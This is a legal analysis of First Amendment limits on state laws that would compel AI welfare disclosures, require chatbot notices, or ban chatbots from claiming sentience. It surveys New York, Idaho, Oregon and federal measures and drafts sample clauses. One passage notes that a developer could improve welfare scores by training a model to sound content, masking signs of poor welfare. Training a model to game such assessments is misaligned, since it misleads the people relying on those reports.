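A state's best response to *Brown* is to define the problem as public ignorance, since nobody disputes that the public knows little about how developers test their models. The state then need not prove that models suffer, because its aim is to find out whether they do. This argument, which Leval made about the hormone, is reasonable as policy but doubtful as a compelling interest, because a legislature could claim ignorance about almost anything. It would also be harder to accept here than in the milk case, where everyone agreed that cows could fall ill, whereas it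 is uncertain whether AI models can be harmed at all.

Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding but still requires evidence. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court required a state to show that the harm it cites is real and that its rule will materially reduce that harm. A legislature could probably show that customers lack information about model welfare, but no one can currently show that models are being harmed.

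### Would publication change anything?

If the state said it wanted developers to treat models better, a court applying intermediate scrutiny would ask whether reports have that effect. California had evidence that emissions reports change how companies behave. No comparable study exists for welfare reports, and only one leading developer has published them regularly.

Mandated welfare disclosures may also achieve less than emissions disclosures. A company can usually lower its reported emissions only by emitting less, whereas, as Xiao and colleagues' objection implies, a developer might improve its welfare scores by training the model to sound content. A duty to publish the scores could therefore reward the developer that best hides signs of poor welfare. Requiring developers to describe relevant training as well as scores would reduce this problem but make the law more intrusive.

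It would be easier to show that publication informs a choice. In *Amestoy*, 86% of people in one survey preferred milk from untreated cows before they read Vermont's sign, and 73% did afterwards. Leval mentioned the figures to show that the sign made treated milk more acceptable. They also suggest that a few sentences of context can change what people want to buy. A state could test a sample welfare report the same way, though *Zauderer* might not require it to.

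Under strict scrutiny, a challenger would also ask why the state had singled out AI. In *Brown*, the Court faulted California for restricting video games but not cartoons that had similar effects in the studies. It said that such gaps raise doubts about whether a government is really pursuing the interest it claims. If a state required developers to report on the welfare of chatbots but did not require farms to do the same for chickens, whose capacity to suffer is far better established, a developer could argue that the state cared more about embarrassing AI companies than about preventing suffering. The state could reply that people can investigate chickens without a company's help, but this is only partly true of conditions on a particular farm.

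### What the state could do instead

**Voluntary reporting.** The majority in *Amestoy* thought farmers who did not use the hormone could label their own milk. Leval objected that some states allowed no labels about the hormone at all, which made voluntary labelling impractical for companies selling across state lines. In *Brown*, the video game industry already had a system that rated each game submitted to it, and federal regulators had found that the industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping adult products from children. About 20% of children under 17 could still buy games rated for older players, but the Court did not think a state had a compelling interest in closing such a modest gap.

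AI developers have nothing like that system, so the gap covers most of the industry. A challenger would answer that no state has tried to encourage voluntary reporting, for example with tax credits or research grants for developers that publish.

A state could pay an outside group to interview any publicly available model. The group could ask Anthropic's 41 questions, or better ones, and publish the answers under the state's name. It could also give every developer's models the same tests, which would make the results easier to compare than companies' own reports. Funding basic research on consciousness would address the uncertainty about AI sentience more directly than either the group's assessments or the companies' reports.

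Outsiders, however, would need a developer's cooperation to study distress expressed during training, the model's internal states, or versions that the company never released. A process disclosure also covers what the developer did, which no outside test can reveal. These are the parts of a report that a state could most plausibly call necessary.

How much this alternative mattered would depend largely on the level of review. According to Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale, the state's option to make its own estimates in *Sanchez* counted against the Scope 3 reporting requirement under strict scrutiny but did not defeat the Scope 1 and 2 requirements under intermediate scrutiny.

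**Direct rules on treatment.** In *Stevens*, Alito defended a restriction on speech partly because officials could rarely prosecute the cruelty itself, since people made crush videos in secret and often kept their faces off camera. A state knows who the large AI developers are, so it could regulate their conduct directly, for example by requiring them to let a model end an abusive conversation. *National Pork Producers* suggests that a state could also ban the sale of models made in ways it considers cruel, if it treated in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

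That power makes a disclosure law harder for a state to defend. Such a ban would cost developers far more than a report, but under the First Amendment courts compare the options by how much they burden speech, not by their expense. The Ninth Circuit reasoned the same way about direct limits on emissions in *Sanchez*.

The state has a better reason than California did to gather information before regulating conduct directly. Regulators know that emissions do harm and roughly how to reduce them, but nobody knows what treatment would be good for a model, or whether the question makes sense. A legislature that wrote treatment rules now would be guessing, and some of those rules could themselves restrict speech by controlling what a model says. Gathering information first would be more cautious, but the state could do that without compulsory public reports, by funding research or having developers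 file their findings privately with a regulator.

None of these alternatives is likely to defeat a law under *Zauderer*. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would need to explain why it had passed them over. For a process or results disclosure, it could plausibly point to the limits on what outsiders can observe. Under strict scrutiny, it would probably have to show that the alternatives could not work. A state would have the best chance of showing this if it had already funded independent tests and invited developers to report voluntarily, and could document what it still had not learned.

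## Can a state make chatbots say that they have no feelings?

No state requires developers to warn that their models might suffer. Several states do regulate what a chatbot may tell users about its own feelings, and all of those laws push chatbots towards denying that they have any. These laws raise the same First Amendment problem as a required warning would, though they favor the opposite message.

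### New York's notice

Since November 2025, New York has required anyone who operates or provides an AI companion to tell the user, in speech or writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human", according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The notice must come at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, according to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

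Nothing in that notice concerns feelings. But a bill introduced in March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required a notice saying that the companion "is a computer program and not a human being", followed by a second sentence, "It is unable to feel human emotion". Written notices would have had to be in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The law that New York enacted two months later contains neither sentence and lets operators choose their own words.

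The enacted notice should easily pass the *Zauderer* test because it states an undisputed fact about the operator's own service. Even judges who would limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception could accept it, because a program built to imitate a human relationship can mislead people about what they are talking to. An operator's best objection would be to the three-hour reminders, which interrupt users who already know they are talking to a program. San Francisco lost its soda case because its own evidence suggested that a smaller warning would work, and similar evidence about less frequent reminders could weaken New York's defense.

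### "It is unable to feel human emotion"

If a legislature revived the longer notice, a court would have to decide what its second sentence means. Most users would probably take it to mean that the program has no feelings. Experts disagree about whether that is true, but the typical AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought it very unlikely that the systems of 2024 had subjective experience, so a judge might accept a denial about those systems despite some dissent. But the word "unable" rules out even the possibility of feeling, and the statute's wording would stay the same as models changed. The researchers gave much higher odds of subjective experience for 2034.

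The state could reply that the sentence means only that the program lacks *human* emotion. A program can't feel human emotion because it isn't human, and the same is true of a dog, whatever else either might feel. On this reading the sentence is true by definition, and Anthropic could display it while remaining uncertain whether the program feels anything.

This reading probably wouldn't save the notice. California's glyphosate warning was also true by definition, and the Ninth Circuit still asked what ordinary shoppers would understand. Few people who read that a companion is unable to feel human emotion would conclude that it may feel some other kind.

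The definitional reading also makes the sentence pointless, because users have already read in the notice that the companion is not a human being, and they learn nothing new from a second sentence that merely follows from the first. The state could call the second sentence uncontroversial only if it added nothing to the first, but then the state could not justify requiring it.

If *Zauderer* did not apply, the state could still cite a strong interest in protecting lonely or suicidal users from a harmful attachment to a chatbot, which is a more familiar goal than protecting the chatbot. But the plainer notice already serves that interest, and the state could add a sentence that takes no position on sentience, such as "Software generates everything this companion says about its feelings." Suleyman and Anthropic could both accept that. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would therefore have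 good reason to find that the flat denial goes further than necessary. It might even apply strict scrutiny, as the court in the Texas food case did, because the state had dictated the exact words.

### Bans on claiming to be sentient

Other laws restrict what chatbots say instead of requiring a notice. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. It also reports that operators commonly have to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human or sentient when the user is a minor.

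The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), which takes effect in July 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making statements that would lead reasonable people to believe they are interacting with a human. Its first example is "explicit claims that the conversational AI service is sentient or human". The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) similarly covers statements that "explicitly claim that the artificial intelligence companion is sentient or human". It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), and lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Arizona Legislature considered a bill with the same wording as Idaho's, but MultiState reports that Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it.

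These clauses treat a claim to be sentient as a way of posing as human, but a chatbot that said "I am a computer program, and I have feelings" would claim sentience without misleading anyone about whether it was human. A court could avoid much of the constitutional problem by applying the ban only to claims that mislead people in that way. New York's highest court saved the state's Hateful Conduct Law with a similarly narrow reading. A chatbot that says it doesn't know whether it is sentient does not explicitly claim to be, so Idaho and Oregon probably allow that answer.

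New York's newest law is much broader. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". It separately bars features that are "deceptive as to minors concerning the mechanical and non-sentient nature" of the system. The second clause assumes that the system is not sentient.

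The law defines deception to include anything with a tendency to deceive "credulous and unthinking minors". A chatbot that told a child "I don't know whether I have feelings" could therefore expose its operator to a penalty of up to $25,000, even though that answer matches Anthropic's stated view of its own models. Under the ban on fictional characters, a chatbot that played Pinocchio for a ten-year-old might also break the law.

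The law also affects adults. It covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots, and an operator may offer the banned features only to users who have passed an age check. An adult who hasn't passed one gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

### Proposals in Congress and the Ohio legislature

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), in the version a committee reported in May 2026, would require every covered chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and would forbid it to claim to be human. It would not ban claims of sentience. The bill mentions sentience only in its definition of an AI companion, which can include a chatbot with a persistent persona that "holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity". Minors would be barred from using AI companions, so a claim of sentience could help bring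 a chatbot under that ban. Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, reported in June that the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate.

A House bill would go further. The Office of Rep. Miller-Meeks' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) contains the same ban on explicit claims of sentience as Idaho's law.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would also bar them from marrying, owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year.

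Neither Ohio's bill nor Missouri's compels speech, but a state could base a required notice on a declaration that AI systems are not sentient. If Ohio enacted its bill and then made companies tell customers, "Under Ohio law, this system is not sentient," that sentence would be literally true. Ohio could cite the day care ruling in *Foothills*, but the notice in that case described rights that parents could use. Ohio would have a stronger case for a notice that the system cannot own property or marry, because a legislature can create those legal consequences but can't make a system unable to feel.

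### Is a chatbot's output speech?

A required notice is the company's speech, whatever a court decides about the chatbot's other output. A state could not avoid the First Amendment by making the chatbot deliver the notice, just as New Hampshire could not avoid it in *Wooley* by printing its motto on a licence plate. But if a chatbot's output isn't protected speech, a ban on what it says looks like ordinary product regulation, and a state would have little trouble defending it.

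The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion app, after her 14-year-old son formed a relationship with one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

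Conway's ruling was provisional, and no appeals court reviewed it. Tulfo and Liu note that Character.AI later agreed to settle with the family. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Character.AI and Google, another defendant, settled suits in January 2026.

The free speech group FIRE supported the company's position on speech. Its *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, adjust a model, write its standing instructions and filter its answers. This argument is fairly strong for statements about feelings. Anthropic has thought carefully about how Claude should discuss its own nature, and a company that trains its model to deny having feelings has also decided what it wants users to hear. It is weaker for a sentence that no one at the company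 intended or foresaw.

A more recent decision protects people who use AI to express themselves. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated election images against a former legislator and his political committee, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). The disputed mailers showed candidates holding pride flags. People chose those images and sent them to voters, so the ruling is little help with a sentence that a chatbot composes when it answers a child.

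### How the bans would fare

Even if a court decided that the output was not the developer's speech, users could claim a right to hear it. Minors have First Amendment rights too, and the Supreme Court held in *Brown*, the video game case, that a state has no general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. A teenager who asks a chatbot about machine consciousness could object to a law that permits only one answer.

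If the output is protected, the state's best argument is that the claims are misleading commercial speech, which a state may ban outright. That argument works well against a paid companion that says it is human. It also has some force against one that says it is definitely sentient, since nobody knows enough to be sure. It is a much weaker defense of New York's broader clause, which could cover a model that says it doesn't know whether it is sentient. Many of these conversations also have nothing to do with a sale, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on them.

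The bans are also one-sided, because they forbid a chatbot to say that it is sentient but let it say with equal confidence that it is not. A challenger would call that viewpoint discrimination, which a state can rarely justify. Oregon has a partial answer, because its law also forbids material misrepresentations to minors about a companion's "capabilities". A developer that considers the question open could argue that a flat denial also breaks that rule, so its safest answer in Oregon would be to express uncertainty. In New York, the safest answer would be "no", and a ban that leaves an operator only one safe reply to a direct question comes close to compelling that reply.

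Under strict scrutiny, protecting children is a compelling interest, but *Brown* requires evidence that the restricted speech causes the harm. A state could point to the deaths behind suits like *Garcia*, but it would have more trouble showing that claims of sentience contributed to them separately from the romance, dependence and encouragement of self-harm that these laws also address. Less restrictive alternatives also weaken the state's case. According to FIRE, California's new law bars chatbots from telling minors that they are human, and the GUARD Act would do the same for all users. Neither bans claims of sentience as such, which suggests that a legislature can prevent the main confusion without ruling on whether AI systems feel anything, though FIRE objects even to California's version.

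### The lawsuits so far

No suit against any of these chatbot laws has been reported. New York's law is the most likely target. Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups have called the law unconstitutionally vague and overly broad. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Boston 25 News, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

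The closest cases concern warnings on social media. In 2025 a federal court in Colorado blocked a law that required a warning for underage users, and the state has appealed. The trade group NetChoice (2026) relies on that ruling in its complaint against a similar Minnesota law. *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* (Berg, 2026) reports that NetChoice also sued New York over mental health warning labels on November 13, 2026, arguing that the state was making companies speak its "preferred message". A chatbot operator required to display "It is unable to feel human emotion" could make the same argument.

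A win might help only the company that sued. The Montana judge declined to block the election law for everyone, citing a recent Supreme Court decision that limits such orders. If Anthropic alone challenged a law requiring chatbots to deny having feelings and won, chatbots from companies with no objection could keep displaying the denial.

### If sentience is too contested for a warning

If a court struck down the sample notice, "Scientists have not ruled out that this AI system can suffer", because machine sentience was too controversial for the state to dictate what developers say about it, a developer challenging a required denial would cite that decision. If a notice is controversial because of its topic, both notices fail, since both are about machine sentience. If it is controversial because it makes a company take a side, both can still fail, but different developers would probably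 challenge them. Anthropic would object to the denial, and a developer that shares Suleyman's views would object to the warning.

If legislators who want AI declared nonsentient oppose a welfare disclosure law by arguing that the science is unsettled, they weaken the case for any denial they might later want to require. Similarly, a developer that tells a court that AI systems certainly cannot feel helps a state that wants to make every chatbot say so.

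However, a court that asked how many experts dispute a statement would probably accept a denial that current systems have feelings more readily than a claim that they suffer. A state could also defend the denial as a way to protect children, whereas a warning about AI suffering mainly protects the AI, and no court has recognised that interest.

More careful wording would narrow the difference. "Nobody has shown that this AI system can feel anything" is as accurate as the sample warning and consistent with it, but the two leave opposite impressions. A judge who looked only at the literal text, as Fletcher did with Berkeley's phone notice, would have reason to accept both. The glyphosate majority instead asked what customers would take away, and a judge who followed that approach would have reason to reject both. Because the controversy is the same, a court that upheld only one would need to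 base the distinction on the evidence or the state's purpose.

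## Which forms of disclosure duty would be likely to survive a challenge?

A required denial of feelings and a required warning about suffering share a weakness because the state dictates the wording of both. The other three sample clauses let the developer choose the wording, which should help those clauses survive a challenge. How much it helps depends on what the developer must write about and which test the court applies.

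### The clauses under each test

A court would first ask whether the required speech is commercial. A state's best precedents for the process and results clauses are the rulings on drug prices and direct emissions, which treated reports on a company's own business as commercial speech. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges hearing xAI's appeal appeared sceptical of the company and cited both rulings, which suggests they think the rulings matter for AI too. A win for California would help a process disclosure most because that disclosure, like the one California requires, describes what a developer did while building a product.

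It is harder to predict whether a duty to disclose test results would survive. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Judge Bernal treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. Welfare scores could serve the same purpose, but only for customers who care about a model's welfare.

The conclusion clause would probably fail at this stage, at least in the Ninth Circuit. That court objected that California's climate-risk law made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question" (quoted by WilmerHale). A developer that must estimate whether its model is sentient and say how it will respond faces a question at least as speculative. The scripted statement has a stronger claim to be commercial speech because, like a cigarette warning, it appears beside a product on sale.

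The next question is whether the speech is factual and uncontroversial. A process disclosure is factual, and a judge would call it controversial only by treating any disclosure about AI sentience as controversial. Test results are also factual if developers report them carefully, although readers may infer more than the results show. An estimate of sentience is a judgment rather than a fact. The scripted statement is literally true, but that may not be enough, because the Ninth Circuit rejected California's glyphosate warning even though it was literally true.

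*First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide for legislators from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a required notice in a developer's terms of service that AI "may pose existential risks to humanity". It warns that courts may not accept such a notice as factual or uncontroversial. The scripted statement about suffering is very similar, since it would also make a company announce a grave possibility that it may not believe in.

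Finally, the court would compare the clause with the state's alternatives. The state has the weakest alternatives when only the developer knows the facts, which favours the process clause and, to a lesser extent, the results clause. The other two clauses are much easier to replace. The state could pay consciousness researchers for an estimate, and they would probably know more about the subject than most developers. It could also publish the scripted sentence itself.

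The table gives predictions. No court has ruled on any clause like these.

| Clause | Court that reads *Zauderer* broadly | Court that starts from *Central Hudson* | Court that finds noncommercial speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process disclosure | Likely survives: it covers past events, and a short answer is enough | Probably survives: only the developer has the information | Probably fails: no court has recognised a compelling interest here, and the state could encourage voluntary reports |
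| Results disclosure | Probably survives if developers use their own labels, though some judges would object to the topic or to the impression the scores leave | Could go either way: the state must show that scores of doubtful reliability still help buyers | Likely fails: a challenger could attack the scores' accuracy as well as the state's interest |
| Conclusion disclosure | Likely fails: both the estimate and the planned response are judgments | Probably fails: the state could commission its own estimates | Very likely fails: it compels views on a disputed moral question |
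| Scripted statement | Probably fails: many readers would take it as a warning about the product, which experts dispute | Probably fails: the state could publish the sentence itself | Very likely fails: the state dictates every word |

A clause that fails under *Zauderer* can still be defended under intermediate scrutiny, though this helps neither of the two weak clauses much. The choice of standard matters most for the results clause. In New York, the state could hope for *Zauderer* review, because courts there have recently applied it to reports on a company's own policies. In California, intermediate scrutiny is more likely, because recent Ninth Circuit panels have gone straight to it.

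### What the critics would change

Critics of disclosure mandates would remove most welfare reports from the first column. Morgan (2025) argues in *It's Time for the Supreme Court to Fix the Zauderer Problem*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, that the Court should confine the Zauderer test to deceptive advertising or overrule it. Morgan relies on Judge Brown's dissent in the meat labelling case, which argued that a state may require a correction only when it could ban the uncorrected advertisement. Most welfare reports would not correct advertising that a state could ban. Morgan accepts that states should easily meet the ordinary First Amendment standard where the risk of fraud is real.

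FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* agrees with *Riley* that compelled statements of fact are suspect, as compelled opinions are. It mainly criticizes bills that require labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, and says these bills "are not aimed at any specific problem at all". An AI welfare disclosure law justified only by the public's right to know would be open to the same objection.

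Morgan also says that nobody really reads many of the disclaimers businesses already have to provide. That is a reasonable worry about a 27-page welfare assessment, and it would matter under *Central Hudson*, which requires a state to show that publication achieves something. A state could answer that commentators such as Mowshowitz read these assessments closely and tell others what is in them, but the people they reach follow AI and may not be the ones deciding which model to buy.

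Defending California's training data law, Stephany Kim of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know about them". Her argument is strongest for a process disclosure, because only the developer can provide the information. It is weakest for a conclusion disclosure, because a developer has no special way of knowing whether its system is sentient.

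### Drafting a stronger clause

A legislature could improve the results clause by rewriting it:

A hypothetical statute might read, "A developer that sells access to a model must publish the results of any tests it has run on the model's self-reports, preferences or expressions of emotion. The developer may use its own names for the tests and may add any comment, including that it considers them meaningless."

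This version covers only tests the developer has already run, so it requires no new opinion. Like the original, it lets a developer avoid publication by not testing, but adding the process clause would at least make the developer disclose that it had not tested.

Requiring developers to disclose all existing documents would be riskier. The existence of an internal memo arguing that a model might suffer is a fact, but publishing the memo reveals what employees think. Branum cites *Herbert v. Lando*, a 1979 defamation case in which the Supreme Court said that a law exposing the editorial process to examination "merely to satisfy curiosity" would not survive. A developer could argue that its internal debates about how a model should discuss its own nature are editorial. Test scores are easier to separate from those debates.

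The rewritten clause also avoids the words "welfare" and "distress". Legislators would have to be equally careful in the bill's findings and in debate. xAI told Bernal that the real aim of California's training data law was to root out bias, and quoted the state senate's analysis of the bill. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Bernal rejected the argument because the passage came from a supporter's testimony, and the claim appeared neither in the statute nor in any legislator's statements. It would be much harder to dismiss a statutory finding that AI systems may be suffering.

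Letting developers add comments weakens the objection that the law makes them take a side, but the penalties must also leave them free to comment. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary, California's content moderation law penalised companies for "materially omitting or misrepresenting required information". If an AI welfare law used that phrase without limits, an attorney general could accuse a developer of misrepresenting its findings by calling them meaningless. The state could avoid this by penalising only false statements about which tests the developer ran and what the scores were.

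The words "sells access" limit the clause to products on the market. They exclude research models that a university gives away and models that a company uses only internally. A free chatbot funded by advertising might need separate wording. Excluding internal models is a drawback for anyone worried about AI suffering, since a model's welfare doesn't depend on whether it has customers.

The rewritten clause leaves out a requirement to describe any training that affected what the model says about its feelings. That description would make the scores more informative, but requiring it could lead a court to strike down the law. Branum treats disclosures about how a developer shapes a model's expression as "speech about speech", which may face strict scrutiny. The roadmap's example is a requirement to disclose training procedures that stop a model from producing hate speech, and a requirement to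 disclose training that affects what a model says about its feelings would be close to that.

A legislature that wants to include a duty that may not survive a challenge should put it in a separate section. Morrison Foerster explains that in California's climate case, the emissions rules the Ninth Circuit accepted could still be struck down along with the rule it rejected. A severability clause helps but may not be enough, because California courts also ask whether the valid part makes sense by itself and whether the legislature would have passed it alone. Process, results and conclusion duties would be easier to separate if each had its own section and penalty, and if no duty depended on the answer to another.

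### Confidential filing

A state could require developers to file their findings with a regulator instead of publishing them. Bernal considered this difference important. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he classified the training data law as direct disclosure to the public rather than a report to the government. A court might not start from strict scrutiny when reviewing a filing requirement.

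The most useful precedent is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), which Koh cited in *Stolfi*. An investment manager argued that having to file quarterly holdings reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was unconstitutional compelled speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected this claim, reasoning that the reports went to the agency to help it regulate financial markets and did not spread a message to the public. The court did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because the manager could still ask for confidentiality.

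The comparison with SEC reports is imperfect because the SEC regulates the markets those reports describe, while no state regulates how developers treat their models. Branum expects courts to review regulatory reports leniently when they support a rule that does not itself concern speech, and advises legislators to tie the report closely to that rule. One example is a report documenting a developer's compliance with a renewable energy requirement for data centres. A legislature could create a comparable rule on AI welfare, such as a duty to preserve retired models rather than delete them, and require reports on compliance. Those reports would show whether the developer had kept the models, but would reveal little about how the models fare.

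The Supreme Court limited the government's power to require confidential disclosures in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The Court struck down the rule under "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation to an important interest and narrow tailoring, though not the least restrictive means. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities, but the trial court found no case in which having them in advance had helped an investigation. The state had also mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online.

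That case concerned freedom of association, and a welfare report doesn't expose anyone's donors to harassment. A court might still be suspicious of a regulator that collected reports from every developer and did nothing with them. Confidentiality also does little to help the conclusion clause survive a challenge, since it wasn't enough to protect California's requirement to report on risks to children.

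Filing gives up much of what advocates want, because customers and outside researchers could not check the findings and would have to trust the regulator to notice anything important. The state could publish its own summary, which would be the state's speech and not the developer's. But if the summary reproduced most of each filing, a developer could argue that the state was compelling publication indirectly.

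### Conditions on state contracts

States also buy AI systems, and they can ask sellers for information before signing a contract. A public university choosing a chatbot could require each bidder to supply any welfare assessment of the model it is offering, and a developer that objected could decline to bid.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The Court acknowledged that this line is not always clear.

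The university's request would probably be lawful, because it concerns the product the university is buying. A requirement that bidders publish assessments of all their models would be harder to defend, and a requirement that they adopt a policy of taking AI welfare seriously would closely resemble the condition the Court struck down. A state that wanted to publish what it received about the purchased model could seek permission in the contract.

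President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws gives this route some political protection. It calls for legislation that would override many state AI laws but leave in place lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

The main drawback is limited coverage. A company that sells companion chatbots to individuals may never want a state contract, and developers with no assessments might leave state contracts to those that have them. A small state's business might also be worth too little for most developers to answer.

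### Liability for false claims

Critics object least to punishing false statements that developers choose to make. FIRE accepts that a state can hold someone liable for knowingly misrepresenting facts to get money, and says legislators should enforce laws like these before writing new ones for AI.

A state would do much better to target claims about testing than claims about sentience, which it can't prove false. If a developer advertised that outside experts had assessed its model and found no expressions of distress, the state could check whether the experts existed and what they found. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which may be hard when they buy the software to write code.

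This approach could discourage reporting, since a company that publishes 27 pages of findings lets critics search them for errors, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that risk. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting developers from liability for honest mistakes in a published assessment.

A recent Ninth Circuit decision suggests that a reporting duty would be vulnerable to challenge if it were triggered by a developer's public statements about AI consciousness, such as essays or interviews. *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026) concerned a law that barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. The court applied strict scrutiny because only speech on those topics triggered the law, and it kept the law blocked. The reporting duty would also depend on the topic of speech. A duty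 triggered by advertising for a particular product would be safer, because courts give commercial speech less protection.

### Who could sue, and when

A developer covered by the law could sue as soon as it faced a realistic prospect of enforcement, as xAI did when the training data law took effect. It could also wait and raise the same objections as a defence, and the court could then examine an actual report instead of predicting what one would say.

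Trade associations can sue for their members, so a company need not put its own name on a lawsuit about AI suffering. To challenge the employer meetings law before it took effect, one association in Tallman had to show that at least some of its members had held meetings the law arguably covered, would have continued to hold them without the law, and faced a credible threat of enforcement by the state or by employees. Because it did, the court did not need to consider whether the other two associations could sue.

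To challenge a welfare law, an association would need at least one member that sells a covered model and does not want to publish what the law requires, which should be easy to find. Anthropic would find it harder to show harm from a process clause it already satisfies than from the conclusion clause.

If the law also let customers sue, a developer could cite their potential lawsuits as a further threat. But an order against the attorney general might not stop customers from suing, so the developer could win its case and still have to defend itself against them.

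### The federal government's position

The December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. It also told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. A memo set up the task force the following month, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

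The order does not invalidate any state law, and it expressly creates no right that developers could enforce in court. Part of its practical threat to states is financial, because those whose AI laws the Commerce Department calls onerous could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state could therefore drop a welfare law before any judge had considered it.

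The federal government has joined one suit against a state AI law, on equal protection rather than free speech grounds. On April 9, 2026, xAI challenged a Colorado law intended to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", or unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people of different races, sexes and other groups. The law also required developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce that risk. xAI's complaint included a compelled speech claim about those disclosures, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the court granted the motion.

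It is unclear whether this counts as carrying out the order. The order names Colorado's law as an example of what is wrong with state regulation. However, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, and that the Commerce Department had missed its March deadline for publishing a list of onerous laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign that it would go to court to enforce the order. Colorado had repealed the rules by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), so the court may never decide xAI's claim about the disclosures.

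No federal suit against a state AI disclosure law on free speech grounds has been reported. An AI welfare law would be a plausible target, since it would add a reporting duty that the administration could call burdensome and ideological. The White House has said it won't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times. This gives states another reason to present the required reports as information for buyers.

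The government could file a brief supporting a developer's First Amendment claim, but if it sued on its own, it would more naturally argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with federal rules. The argument about federal rules could become stronger, because the order tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission's deadline for starting is counted from the date the Commerce Department publishes its list. If the commission adopted such a standard and courts accepted its authority, even a process disclosure that satisfied the First Amendment could be unenforceable.
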